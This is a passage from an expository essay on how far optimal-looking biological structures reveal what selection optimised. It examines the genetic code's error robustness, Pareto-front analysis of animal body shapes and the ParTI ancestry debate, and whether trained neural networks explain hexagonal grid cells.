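| Avoid added nitrogen, marine data | Rozhoňová and Payne | amino acids permuted | 11.5% | 3.1 |
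| Few peaks for GB1 | Rozhoňová and colleagues | amino acids permuted | 0.037% | 11.4 |

These scores do not rank the objectives, because they come from different sets of codes. In a set of only 1,152 codes, for example, no objective can score more than 10.2 bits.

### Robustness as a by-product

The standard code could also be robust without selection for robustness, if the way it grew made robust codes likely. Steven Massey has proposed that the early code had fewer amino acids and that cells added new ones by duplicating the genes for the molecules that match amino acids to codons. The copies would at first have been nearly identical to the originals, so they would have tended to match similar amino acids to similar codons. Rozhoňová and Payne raise the same possibility when they warn that most random-code tests ignore the code's history, which can make a by-product look like the result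 of selection.

In such a history, some codes are much more likely than others, and the calculation of optimisation power has to account for that. The standard code's score would fall from 20 bits to 3.3 if one in ten codes that grew by duplication were as robust.

A second proposal, the coevolution theory, starts from the fact that cells make some amino acids from others. According to *Simulated evolution applied to study the genetic code optimality*, the theory holds that the early code contained only the precursors, whose codons gradually passed to the amino acids made from them. Robustness would then result from shared chemistry. Freeland and Hurst argued against this. Amino acids made by the same pathway tend to share the first letter of their codons, so the theory predicts that nearly all the robustness should be to changes in the second and third letters. But with equal error weights,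 22% of random codes beat the standard code on second-letter changes, and only 0.3% on first-letter changes. Freeland and Hurst defend the same view in a second paper, *Load minimization of the genetic code* (1998), subtitled "history does not explain the pattern".

Amino acids may also have bound directly to their codons or to the matching triplets in early RNA, in which case similar amino acids would probably have bound to similar triplets. Seo and colleagues doubt that this determined the whole code, because the measured attraction between amino acids and RNA bases is weak and unspecific, and because the cell's decoding molecules still work when researchers alter the triplets that recognise codons. But they think chemical attraction may have influenced the earliest assignments.

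Reconstructions of the early code have not settled the matter. Novozhilov and Koonin studied possible early codes with ten amino acids, in which the third letter made no difference, and found them exceptionally robust. *Optimality Properties of a Proposed Precursor to the Genetic Code* (2009) found a different precursor to be about a hundred times less exceptional than the standard code. If Novozhilov and Koonin's reconstruction is right, the code may have become robust while it was still small, through selection or for other reasons. The reconstructions depend on assumptions about which amino acids came first and where they belonged in the table.

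### What other codes could add

A code that limits the harm from misreading will often limit the harm from mutations too. If many independent codes had survived, we could look for codes that do well on one objective and badly on the other. Only one survived, so researchers have to look for such codes among random ones.

Freeland and Hurst tried to separate selection for tolerance of misreading from selection for tolerance of mutations. They took the code that did best when transitions were weighted equally at all positions, as for mutations, and tested it on misreading. Of a million random codes, 872 beat it on that test, while only one beat the standard code. That one code responded to transition weights much as the standard code did. They inferred that selection may have acted on misreading, with tolerance of mutations as a side effect. The method is sensible, but a single example in each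 direction is weak evidence.

Some organisms and mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, use variant codes, but these are modified copies of the standard code rather than independent artifacts. Most reassign only a stop codon, which leaves most proteins unchanged. Itzkovitz and Alon found that nearly all the variants still stop translation early after a frameshift. This adds little evidence that selection favoured early stopping, because the variants inherited most of their codon assignments from the standard code. The variants are more useful for showing which properties can change. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, error tolerance varied little between natural codes, while the match to amino acid demand varied more.

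Engineered codes could provide a more direct test. One redesigned genome for the bacterium *E. coli* does not use seven codons from four blocks. If each block can encode any of the 20 amino acids or stop, there are 21⁴ = 194,481 possible codes. Rozhoňová and colleagues analysed all of them computationally. A laboratory could in principle build two of these codes that tolerate misreading equally well but differ in how soon translation stops after a frameshift, and compare how fast bacteria with each code grow.

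The results would be hard to interpret. *E. coli*'s genes have been adapting to the standard code for billions of years, and existing bacteria with altered codes are measurably less fit. The experimenters would have to separate the fitness lost by changing codes from the fitness lost by using the new one. Even then, they would learn only how much early stopping matters to a modern bacterium, whose ribosomes may slip much less often than those of the first cells.

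## Animal body shapes and the tasks they trade off

Evolution has produced thousands of species of birds, bats and rodents, which biologists can compare as artifacts of the same process, each adapted to a different habitat. *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues, 2012) proves a theorem about species that trade off the same few tasks. If we plot each animal's measurements as a point, the points should lie on a line for two tasks and in a triangle for three. The theorem doesn't require a formula for fitness, which biologists rarely have.

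### From tasks to shapes

Suppose that birds use their beaks to probe flowers and crack seeds. The best beak for probing is 20 mm long and 8 mm deep, and the best for cracking is 12 mm long and 16 mm deep. Shoval and colleagues call the best shape for a task its archetype. They assume that each task has one archetype, that performance at the task falls as a shape gets further from that archetype, and that the same measure of distance applies to every task. They also assume that fitness rises with performance at each task.

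A beak 14 mm long and 10 mm deep is 6.3 mm from both archetypes. The nearest point on the straight line between them, a beak of 16 by 12 mm, is 5.7 mm from both. A bird with that beak is better at both tasks, so selection favours it however much each task matters. For the same reason, for every beak off the line, some beak on the line is better at both tasks. The line is the Pareto front, a term from economics and engineering for the designs that nobody can improve at one task without making them worse at another.

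The importance of each task determines which point on the line is best. Let A and B be the archetypes for probing and cracking, and let v be the bird's beak. If performance falls in proportion to squared distance, and probing has a weight of 0.75 in fitness, selection maximises

−0.75·|v − A|² − 0.25·|v − B|².

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = 0.75·A + 0.25·B, which is a beak of 18 by 10 mm. Under other fitness functions, the best shape is still a weighted average of the archetypes. Each archetype's weight is proportional to how fast fitness rises with performance at its task, multiplied by how fast that performance falls with squared distance from the archetype.

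We therefore can't infer the importance of a task from the shape alone. If performance at cracking fell three times as steeply, the 18 by 10 mm beak would be best when probing had a weight of 0.9 rather than 0.75. The same beak maximises both fitness functions, so they are equivalent objectives for it.

With three tasks, the front is the whole triangle between the archetypes. If a shape lies outside the triangle, we can draw a straight line that separates them, and a small step straight towards that line brings the shape closer to all three corners. If a shape x lies inside, it is a weighted average of the corners A₁, A₂ and A₃, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Every other shape y then satisfies

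Σ wᵢ|y − Aᵢ|² = |y − x|² + Σ wᵢ|x − Aᵢ|².

The left side is larger than the last term, so y is farther than x from at least one archetype and performs worse at that archetype's task. The proof also works for more tasks and any number of measurements. Four tasks, for example, give a tetrahedron. A triangle is flat, so if three tasks shaped the animals, even fifty measurements per animal should vary in only two dimensions.

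If we know the archetypes, this is a complete artifact theorem. Let the class F contain every objective that rises with performance at each of the three tasks. A shape is optimal for at least one objective in F if and only if it lies inside the triangle. But biologists usually don't know the archetypes, and they need many species to infer the tasks because any one animal lies inside countless possible triangles.

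Evolution may not fill the whole front, so an empty middle is compatible with the theorem. Suppose performance at each task follows a bell curve around its archetype, and fitness is the sum of the two performances. If the archetypes are more than two standard deviations apart, the halfway shape is not the best one even when both tasks matter equally, and selection pushes animals towards one specialist or the other. If fitness is instead the product of the performances, the halfway shape is best however far apart the archetypes are.

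The edges may also curve if a change in some trait matters more for one task than for another. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013) studied more general performance functions in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* and found that the edges usually curve only mildly.

### From corners back to tasks

Biologists use the theorem in reverse by counting the corners to estimate the number of tasks and looking at how the animals nearest each corner live. For example, the relative sizes of the three molars in 29 rodent species fall roughly on a line. Plant-eaters are at one end, with molars of similar size, and animal-eaters are at the other, where the archetype has molar areas in the ratio 2:1:0. Omnivores lie in between.

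Shoval and colleagues also analysed published measurements of six species of Darwin's ground finches. Each data point gave the average wing length, lower-leg length, and beak length, depth and width for one species on one island. They took logarithms and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two directions accounted for 99% of the variation. The first, mostly overall size, accounted for 92.6%, and the second, mostly beak shape, accounted for 6.4%.

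The finches form a triangle when plotted along these two directions. To measure how triangular the data are, Shoval and colleagues divided the area of the smallest enclosing triangle by the area inside the tightest convex outline around the points. This t-ratio is 1 for a perfect triangle and was 1.07 for the finches. They then generated 10,000 data sets with the same spread of values in each direction but no relationship between the two. None had a t-ratio as low as 1.07 (P < 0.0001).

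The birds near the corners have different diets. The large ground finch cracks large, hard seeds, the small ground finch eats small seeds, and the cactus finch uses its long beak to feed on cactus flowers when it can. The medium ground finch lies between the corners and has a mixed diet. This fits the theory well, although six species is a very small sample.

The number of corners can differ from the number of tasks. If we plot only two measurements of animals that trade off four tasks, one of the four archetypes may fall inside the triangle formed by the other three. Corners can also outnumber tasks when different organs face separate trade-offs. If a bird's beak trades off three tasks and its feet trade off two others, the combinations give six corners from five tasks. The choice of measurements can also change the pattern. When Shoval and colleagues plotted the rodents' molar sizes without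 correcting for body size, they found a different line, which mostly reflected size and no longer sorted the animals by diet.

If the theorem's assumptions hold and the animals live in varied enough habitats to fill the front, their traits must form a polygon. If we measure the relevant traits and find a round cloud, at least one of these assumptions is false. But finding a polygon does not establish that selection produced it, because the theorem does not exclude other causes. Any set of points in a plane fits inside a large enough triangle, so fitting inside one is not evidence of selection. The case for selection depends on how tightly the triangle fits and on what else could make it fit so tightly.

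### Pareto Task Inference

*Inferring biological tasks using Pareto analysis of high-dimensional data* (Hart, Sheftel et al., 2015) presents Pareto Task Inference (ParTI), a general five-step procedure for this reverse inference. The user supplies a table of measurements and further features of each data point, such as an animal's diet.

1. Reduce the measurements to a few principal components.
2. Fit figures with different numbers of corners, and choose the number beyond which another corner explains little more of the variation.
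3. Estimate where the corners are. They often lie outside the data, in which case they represent hypothetical pure specialists. Repeating the estimate on resampled data shows how uncertain the positions are.
4. Calculate the t-ratio, shuffle each trait separately among the data points, and fit the figure again. After many repetitions, the P value is the share of shuffled data sets that fit their figure better than the real data do.
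5. Sort the data points by their distance from each corner, and look for features that are most common in the nearest group. Correct for the number of features tested.

Hart and colleagues tried the method on the activity of 6,970 genes in 2,106 samples of breast tumours and healthy tissue. The samples formed a tetrahedron, with healthy tissue near one corner and a different type of tumour near each of the others. They acknowledged that mixtures of cells could explain this shape. If each sample contains several types of cell, its gene activity is a weighted average of theirs, and weighted averages form such a shape whether or not selection was involved. They suspected that mixing was not the main cause, because healthy samples gathered at only one corner although they came from different surroundings in the breast.

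The shuffle test compares the data with only one alternative, in which the traits vary independently and every data point is independent of the rest. Rejecting that alternative is weak evidence for selection, because real animals hardly ever meet its conditions.

### Triangles from shared ancestry

Related species resemble one another partly because they inherited their body shape from a common ancestor. In 2013 the biologist Pim Edelaar objected that the finch data contained at most six independent points, one per species. Shoval and colleagues replied in *Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"* (2013) that their predictions held up in new tests that avoided this problem.

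In *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, Sun and Zhang (2021) reject the reply. The new test shuffled the original five measurements and showed that the real data were closer to flat than the shuffled data. Sun and Zhang argue that nearly all body measurements would pass this test, since large birds tend to have large wings, legs and beaks. Their criticism seems right, because flatness is a much weaker property than having three corners.

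Sun and Zhang also simulated evolution without selection. They let 100 traits drift at random along a family tree of 100 species, ran ParTI on the result, and repeated this with 100 different trees. A sound test should report a significant polygon in about 5% of such cases.

| Simulated data, no selection | Share with a significant polygon |
|---|---|
| 100 species related by a random family tree | 75% |
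| 100 species, all equally related | 0% |
| Three partly separate populations, modelled on humans | over 95% |
| 1,000 unrelated individuals, one analysis | 4% |
| 1,000 unrelated individuals, best of 40 analyses | 81% |

Ancestry can have this effect because each large branch of the tree drifts in its own direction, and three widely separated clumps of relatives form a triangle. Shuffling breaks up the clumps, so the real data look unusually triangular by comparison. Checking the features near the corners doesn't reveal the error. When Sun and Zhang simulated features that also drifted along the tree, every corner had its own characteristic features in 72 of the 75 false detections. The finches' diets are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since a cactus finch may have inherited both its beak and its diet from the same ancestor.

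The last row of the table concerns researchers' freedom to choose how they prepare the data. Sun and Zhang raised false detections from 4% to 81% by varying only which traits they excluded.

They concluded that biologists should treat almost all polygons found with ParTI as false until a reliable method confirms them. In *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*, Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2022), who include several of ParTI's developers, called the criticisms baseless. They introduced a new shuffle, SibSwap, which exchanges trait values only between sibling species, those that share an immediate ancestor on the tree. The shuffled data keep the clumps that ancestry creates, so a triangle due only to those clumps still appears after the shuffle and does not stand out in the test.

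Adler and colleagues applied SibSwap to two published triangles. *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015) plots body mass against lifespan for 2,105 species of warm-blooded animals, with bats, shrews and whales near the corners. The other triangle came from *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, about an extinct group of molluscs. Both triangles remained significant, with P = 0.024 for the warm-blooded animals and P = 0.012 for the ammonites. Adler and colleagues do not report a result for the finches.

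An earlier test by Mikami and Iwasaki, which also controls for ancestry, found no significant triangle for the ammonites, the mammals or the finches. Adler and colleagues object that this test generates trait values far outside the real range, so that its artificial ammonite triangles are on average 13 times as large as the original. This is a good reason to prefer SibSwap. However, SibSwap also rejected the false triangles in simulated family trees, which supports Sun and Zhang's claim that the original shuffle is unreliable for related species.

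The ammonites provide separate evidence. Only five genera survived one mass extinction and two survived another, yet each time their descendants filled statistically the same triangle. Sun and Zhang accept that this appears to be a valid argument against ancestry as the cause, but note that few data sets allow it. The argument does not rule out other causes, such as a geometric limit on how a shell can coil, which would have been the same before and after each extinction.

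Adler and colleagues reply that the published studies used standard methods to prepare their data and checked whether the results held under other reasonable choices. The two sides also disagree about a set of yeast strains, each missing one gene. Sun and Zhang found a triangle in the strains' gene activity, although evolution had not had time to optimise the strains. They found nearly the same triangle in repeated measurements of unaltered yeast and suspected laboratory artefacts. Adler and colleagues suggest that the cultures grew in slightly different conditions and adjusted to them, as yeast has evolved to do. They found no significant triangle in the 703 strains that clearly differed from unaltered yeast (P = 0.64). Their explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it by experiment.

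Researchers using SibSwap must decide how closely related two species must be for their values to be swapped. *Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass is shaped by multiple trade-offs* reports tests with many cutoffs, from common ancestors 355 million years ago to ones 20 million years ago. With a cutoff of about 255 million years, the test swaps values only within each of the four classes of land vertebrates. More recent cutoffs make the test stricter because they preserve more of the resemblance between relatives.

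### By-products and constraints

SibSwap controls for ancestry, but a triangle could also result from how bodies grow. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the general form of this objection in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), arguing that many traits of organisms are by-products, like spandrels, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome on rounded arches leaves these spaces, but mosaics fill the ones in St Mark's in Venice so well that a visitor might think the architect designed them for the pictures.

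Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists for dividing an animal into separate traits and explaining each as the best solution to some problem. When a trait looked imperfect, biologists called it the best compromise between competing demands, and when one such explanation failed, they looked for another. The Pareto theorem is a mathematical version of the argument from compromise, so the objection applies to it directly.

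The rodents' molars show how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart. Shoval and colleagues note that when researchers disturb tooth development, the altered molars fall on the same line along which the species differ. The line might therefore be a by-product of how teeth grow. But selection might also have shaped tooth development so that most mutations produce useful molars, in which case the experiment would give the same result.

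Breeding experiments can help show whether development or selection keeps some combinations of traits from appearing in the wild. In *Bicyclus* butterflies, breeders have readily produced combinations of wing traits that lie off the line on which wild butterflies fall. Development evidently allows those combinations, so selection is a better explanation for their absence in the wild. Shoval and colleagues likewise found that, in nearly all the studies covered by one review, development made some changes more likely than others but did not make the rest impossible.

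Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). They argued that biologists assume optimality to test specific ideas about what selection favoured and which constraints it faced, not to show that organisms are optimal. If a prediction fails, biologists revise those ideas. This is a reasonable way to study an animal that we already believe selection has shaped, but it can't answer Gould and Lewontin when the question is whether selection shaped the trait at all, because it never tests that assumption.

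ParTI has the same limitation. The introduction to *ParTIpy*, a recent software package for ParTI, states that the method assumes evolution drives organisms towards Pareto optimality. The inferred tasks are therefore hypotheses, and Adler and colleagues also recommend treating them that way.

### Measuring performance

Shoval and colleagues proposed three ways to refute their explanation in a particular case. Researchers could find an animal from the middle of the triangle that performs a task better than the animals near that task's corner. They could find a mutant that is better at every task than any existing animal. Or they could take a mutant that is worse at every task and see whether its descendants evolve back towards the front. The first two tests require measuring performance, which is easier than measuring fitness.

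Several recent studies calculate performance from an animal's anatomy. *Widespread convergence towards functional optimization in the lower jaws of crocodile-line archosaurs* models theoretical jaw shapes for crocodiles and their extinct relatives, and calculates how well each shape resists stress and how fast it can close. Slender jaws close faster but are weaker than robust ones. This is much better evidence of a trade-off than a triangle would be, because it does not depend on which jaws evolved. Law, Hlusko and Tseng (2025), in *The Carnivoran Adaptive Landscape*, used anatomical stand-ins for function and found trade-offs in carnivores, particularly in the limbs and spine.

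A real trade-off does not guarantee that evolution follows the front. *Adaptive landscapes unveil the complex evolutionary path from sprawling to upright forelimb function and posture in mammals* examines synapsids, the group that includes mammals and their extinct relatives. The forelimb was expected to take a consistently optimal path from each ancestral form to the next, but its optimality rose and fell significantly between the major groups.

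The number of species in each part of the front can also be a poor guide to how much each task mattered. *Unexpectedly uneven distribution of functional trade-offs explains cranial morphological diversity in carnivores* compares the skulls of 132 species with theoretical skull shapes. Many different shapes allow a fast bite, but far fewer allow a strong one, and the diversity of real skulls follows the same pattern. The authors suggest that strong-biting species may be less common because evolution is less likely to reach the few shapes that allow a strong bite. If so, counting the species near each corner would lead us to underestimate the importance of a strong bite.

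## Grid cells and the training objectives that produce them

Neuroscientists can imitate the optimisation of a brain circuit by training an artificial neural network on a task. If the network develops a feature known from brains, they infer that evolution or learning optimised the brain for something similar. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, recommend this method and highlight its success in explaining features of vision and hearing, in both behaviour and neural activity.

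Like a constructor theorem, such an experiment goes from an objective to an artifact, so it doesn't rule out that other objectives could produce the same artifact. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how much these experiments show about grid cells.

### The cells and their likely task

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Moser, Moser and Roudi (2014), in *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, describe their firing locations as a triangular array covering all the space an animal can move in. As a rat crosses a room, a grid cell fires at one point in the array, falls silent, and fires again at the next. The hippocampus contains place cells, which usually fire at only one or a few irregularly placed spots.

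Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, list four facts that an explanation should cover:

- Each cell fires on a hexagonal lattice, in which every firing spot has six equally distant neighbours.
- Cells belong to modules. Within a module, all lattices have the same spacing and orientation, and differ only by a shift.
- Each animal has a handful of modules with different spacings.
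- Some neighbouring cells fire on a module's lattice only when the animal is heading in a particular direction. These are called conjunctive cells.

Most researchers think grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Rodents can do this without landmarks and return from foraging in a roughly straight line.

A simplified track with 20 positions shows why modules would help. With one cell per position, the animal needs 20 cells. If one module has four cells that fire in a repeating sequence and another has five, it needs only nine, because the combination of active cells doesn't repeat until the 21st position. After a step forward, activity in each module moves to the next cell, wherever the animal is. If the nine cells instead represented the positions by 20 arbitrary combinations, the brain would have to store which combination follows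 each one.

There is good evidence that grid cells perform path integration today. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) presents a hand-wired network that tracks position accurately and has units that fire like grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington also cite an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from the region disrupted the grid cells of mice but left their other spatial cells intact. The mice became worse at path integration. But many other circuits could track position, so this doesn't explain why the brain uses hexagonal lattices.

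### Networks that developed grids

The usual experiment trains a recurrent neural network, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next. If g(t) is the activity of its hidden units and a(t) is the simulated animal's velocity, then

g(t+1) = σ(W·g(t) + M·a(t) + b),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights W and M, the offsets b and the weights that lead to the output, until the output correctly reports the animal's position. The researchers then average each hidden unit's activity at every place in the arena to make a map.

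Researchers measure how grid-like a map is by comparing it with shifted copies of itself, then checking how well the resulting pattern matches rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal lattice matches after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. The grid score is how much better the pattern matches at the first set of angles than at the second. A square lattice scores badly because it matches after 90 degrees.

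Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to compute position from velocity. Some hidden units became grid-like, while others resembled border cells, which fire along walls, or band cells, which fire in stripes. Grid-like and border units appeared in an order consistent with studies of developing animals. The networks output a pair of coordinates, and their hidden units could take negative values. Dorrell and Whittington note that many of the grids were square.

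In the same year, Banino and colleagues trained a larger system to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. They found grid-like units in a layer regularised with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The grids disappeared without dropout. Sorscher and colleagues later argued that the hexagonal patterns were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) gave a theory connecting trained networks with hand-wired ones, in which each unit excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away. They trained networks to path-integrate and to report position through simulated place cells. Each place cell's activity was a narrow bump minus a broader one, which peaked at one spot and dipped in a ring around it. When the hidden units were also prevented from having negative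 activity, they developed hexagonal grids with a common orientation.

We can see where the lattice comes from by splitting the output into waves. A plain Gaussian bump consists mostly of very long waves, and no particular wavelength stands out. Subtracting a broader bump of equal volume cancels the longest waves. If the narrow bump has width s and the other is twice as wide, a wave of frequency k has strength

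exp(−s²k²/2) − exp(−2s²k²).

The waves are strongest when s·k is about 0.96, a wavelength of about 6.5 times s. An efficient network uses its limited units to represent the strongest waves, so the units' activity repeats at about that distance.

Requiring activity to be nonnegative favours hexagons over squares. Two equal waves at right angles form a square pattern with values from −2 to 2, while three waves at 60 degrees to one another form a hexagonal pattern with values from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs a smaller upward shift to become nonnegative, although it varies more. Dorrell and Whittington mention this explanation and another that relies on interactions among triplets of waves.

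### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the nonlinear function, the training method, the output and the random starting weights. They counted a network as a successful path integrator if its average error was below 10 cm. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8.

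Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few developed grid-like units, even though the choice of settings and the scoring method both favoured finding them. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had worked in earlier papers, and the grid score can be high for a map with triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern.

The form of the output made the difference.

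| What the network had to output | Hexagonal grids |
|---|---|
| Two coordinates | no |
| Distance and angle | no |
| Gaussian bumps | no |
| Narrow bump minus a broad one of equal height | no |
| Narrow bump minus a broad one, in a dense search of promising heights | 1 run in 1,086 matched the difference of softmaxes |
| Difference of softmaxes | yes, at suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, with several bumps of varied width per output | no |

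A difference of softmaxes is also a narrow bump minus a broad one, but it scales both bumps to the same total activity across the output units. The papers by Sorscher and his co-workers described bumps of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code used softmaxes. If two bumps have the same height and one is twice as wide, the wide one has four times the volume. In the wave calculation, the longest waves then no longer cancel, and the uniform part of the output has about a hundred times the power of the strongest wave.

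The width of the output bumps also determined the spacing of the grid, as the formula implies. Almost every network developed a single module, so getting a different spacing meant training another network with a different bump width. The spacing therefore can't count as a prediction about the brain.

The share of networks that develop grids can't be used to estimate how likely a brain is to develop them, because it depends on which settings the researchers tried and, as Dorrell and Whittington point out, a brain may have unusual settings. The unrealistic outputs are a more serious problem. Real place cells have no inhibitory ring around each firing spot, their spots vary in size, and many cells have more than one. When Schaeffer and colleagues built the varied sizes and multiple spots into the output, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grids.

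A close match to recorded brain activity doesn't establish what the brain was optimised for either. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) reports that trained networks fit neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models. An earlier study found that networks of this kind predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks with higher-dimensional activity score well simply because they give the statistical fit more patterns to combine. Among five architectures they retrained, those with higher-dimensional activity had better published scores, though they call this evidence preliminary.

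### The reply

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2023), Sorscher and his co-workers reassessed the analysis and simulations behind the claim of fragility in light of the earlier theory. That theory does not predict grids in every path integrator. They list nonnegative firing and a centre-surround structure among the conditions for grids, in effect conceding that path integration alone is not enough.

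Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the main 2019 result with softmax outputs. They also confirmed the theory's prediction that no lattice forms outside a certain range of bump shapes. But most networks inside the range had no lattice either, so the theory gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for this kind of network.

The two groups still disagree about what such experiments show. In their rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) repeat that path integrators almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it separately. Their argument is stronger on the question of the brain's objective, because the output that produces grids already favours one wavelength, and nobody has shown that the hippocampus requires such an output. An unusual relationship between place cells and grid cells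 could still exist. Dorrell and Whittington treat it as a possible prediction but currently find no evidence for it.

### Looking for sufficient conditions

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete ended their critique by suggesting five properties that might together be sufficient for grid cells:

- nonnegative activity;
- path integration that works the same way everywhere;
- a number of distinguishable positions that grows exponentially with the number of cells;
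- the ability to correct errors;
- information spread evenly across cells.

They cited *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), by Dorrell and three co-workers, as promising work in this direction. It doesn't specify place-cell outputs at all. Firing rates have to be nonnegative and limited, different positions need different patterns of activity, and for every step Δx there must be a matrix W(Δx) such that

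g(x + Δx) = W(Δx)·g(x) at every position x.

On the 20-position track, the matrix for one step forward shifts the activity in each module to the next cell. Dorrell and his co-workers showed mathematically that this requirement limits the code to a few waves.

The number of modules that appear depends on how the objective rewards telling positions apart. A linear measure of similarity keeps rewarding further separation between positions that are already easy to distinguish. Dorrell and colleagues replaced it with a penalty of exp(−d²/2σ²) for each pair of positions, where d is the distance between their activity patterns. If σ is 1, increasing d from 1 to 2 reduces the penalty by 0.47, while increasing it from 3 to 4 reduces it by only 0.01. Optimisation therefore concentrates on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, which favours combinations of modules.

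Dorrell and Whittington compared the resulting codes when neurons are scarce:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear similarity | place cells with one firing spot | one grid module |
| Nonlinear similarity | cells with several irregular firing spots | several grid modules |

When there are more neurons than positions, place cells are optimal in all four cases. Grids therefore also require a shortage of neurons within this class of objectives.

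This work comes much closer to an artifact theorem than the early experiments, because it compares objectives systematically and shows which change removes which feature. But Dorrell and colleagues introduced the nonlinear penalty after linear ones failed to produce several modules. Its success with modules is therefore weaker evidence than if they had chosen it in advance, as with cost functions for the genetic code. The approach also implies that neighbouring modules are slightly rotated relative to each other, which matches measurements.

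In 2023, Schaeffer and co-workers obtained multiple modules by self-supervised learning, in which the network has no target outputs to copy. This avoids the objection to artificial place cells. Dorrell and Whittington describe the ingredients as nonnegative activity of fixed total strength, a penalty on the amount of activity, a reward for separating positions, and a reward for preserving distances. The network uses a separate weight matrix for each movement. Dorrell and Whittington know of no model besides this one and the earlier one in which several modules emerge as the optimal solution. The two models share the nonlinear penalty, so they are not independent confirmations.

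Preserving distances means that a short step of a given length always changes the activity by the same amount, whatever its direction. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds this property into the way velocity enters the network, and reports that it is crucial for hexagonal patterns in both linear and nonlinear models. However, real grid-cell lattices bend along the walls of trapezoidal rooms, and their spacing shrinks near boundaries, so measured firing maps don't preserve distances everywhere. One defence is that the underlying code remains regular, while walls and other cues shift the animal's estimate of where it is. If so, preserving distances could still be part of the objective, but the defence makes that hypothesis harder to refute.

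None of these models explains all four facts. Those with a separate matrix for each movement don't specify how neurons encode velocity, so they can't produce conjunctive cells. Standard recurrent networks do have to encode velocity, but they perform path integration differently from the brain. Dorrell and Whittington cite experiments in which band-like units did the path integration, and the networks could still track position without their grid cells. The grids had formed because the output or the distance reward favoured them. So a feature can appear in a network trained on the right task without contributing to that task.

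### Is path integration necessary?

Whether grid cells require a path-integration objective depends on which features define the artifact type. If the only defining feature is a hexagonal firing pattern, the objective is not necessary. Statistical methods that compress simulated place-cell activity with a centre-surround profile produce hexagonal patterns without simulating movement. Preserving distances under a suitable limit on activity also produces them. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) even reports grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. A hexagonal firing pattern in a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit evolved for path integration.

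Aligned modules are much better evidence of path integration. The compression and distance-preserving models without path integration produce lattices in two groups rotated by 30 degrees, a pattern that nobody has observed in animals. Adding path integration aligns the two groups. Dorrell and Whittington explain why an objective that rewards only accurate coding would not favour alignment. A grid cell fires identically at two places one lattice spacing apart, so if all the cells in a module share its lattice, none of them can distinguish those places. Rotating some of the lattices would usually improve the code, but would also make the code harder to update after the animal takes a step.

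This rules out coding accuracy as the whole objective, provided codes without alignment were available. It doesn't prove that every possible objective must include path integration. For example, *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* explains grid cells as a sequence code for two-dimensional trajectories, which is a related task but a different account of what the cells encode. The paper describes inferring a purpose for grid cells from their structure as notoriously difficult.

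### Evolution, development and learning

We know a trained network's objective because somebody wrote it down. Natural selection favours better path integration in animals only as far as it improves fitness. Genes then guide the development of the circuit, and learning adjusts its connections, perhaps without measuring errors in position.

*A single-cell spiking model for the origin of grid-cell patterns* (D'Albis and Kempter, 2017) shows that two local mechanisms are enough to generate a grid in a model of a single neuron. The neuron strengthens or weakens its inputs according to the timing of electrical pulses, and it becomes less responsive after firing a lot. The model has no path-integration objective, but natural selection may have favoured these mechanisms because the resulting grids helped animals find their way. Alternatively, the mechanisms may have existed for other reasons, with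 grids as a by-product that animals later put to use.

Development could also supply some of the structure. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* describes a theory in which grid-like activity in the cortex before birth guides connections to form in a periodic pattern. In other models, separate modules arise from gradual changes in the properties of neurons across the tissue. Dorrell and Whittington note that one such model predicts spacings that appear to match measurements well. If modules form this way, several might appear without selection specifically for having more than one.

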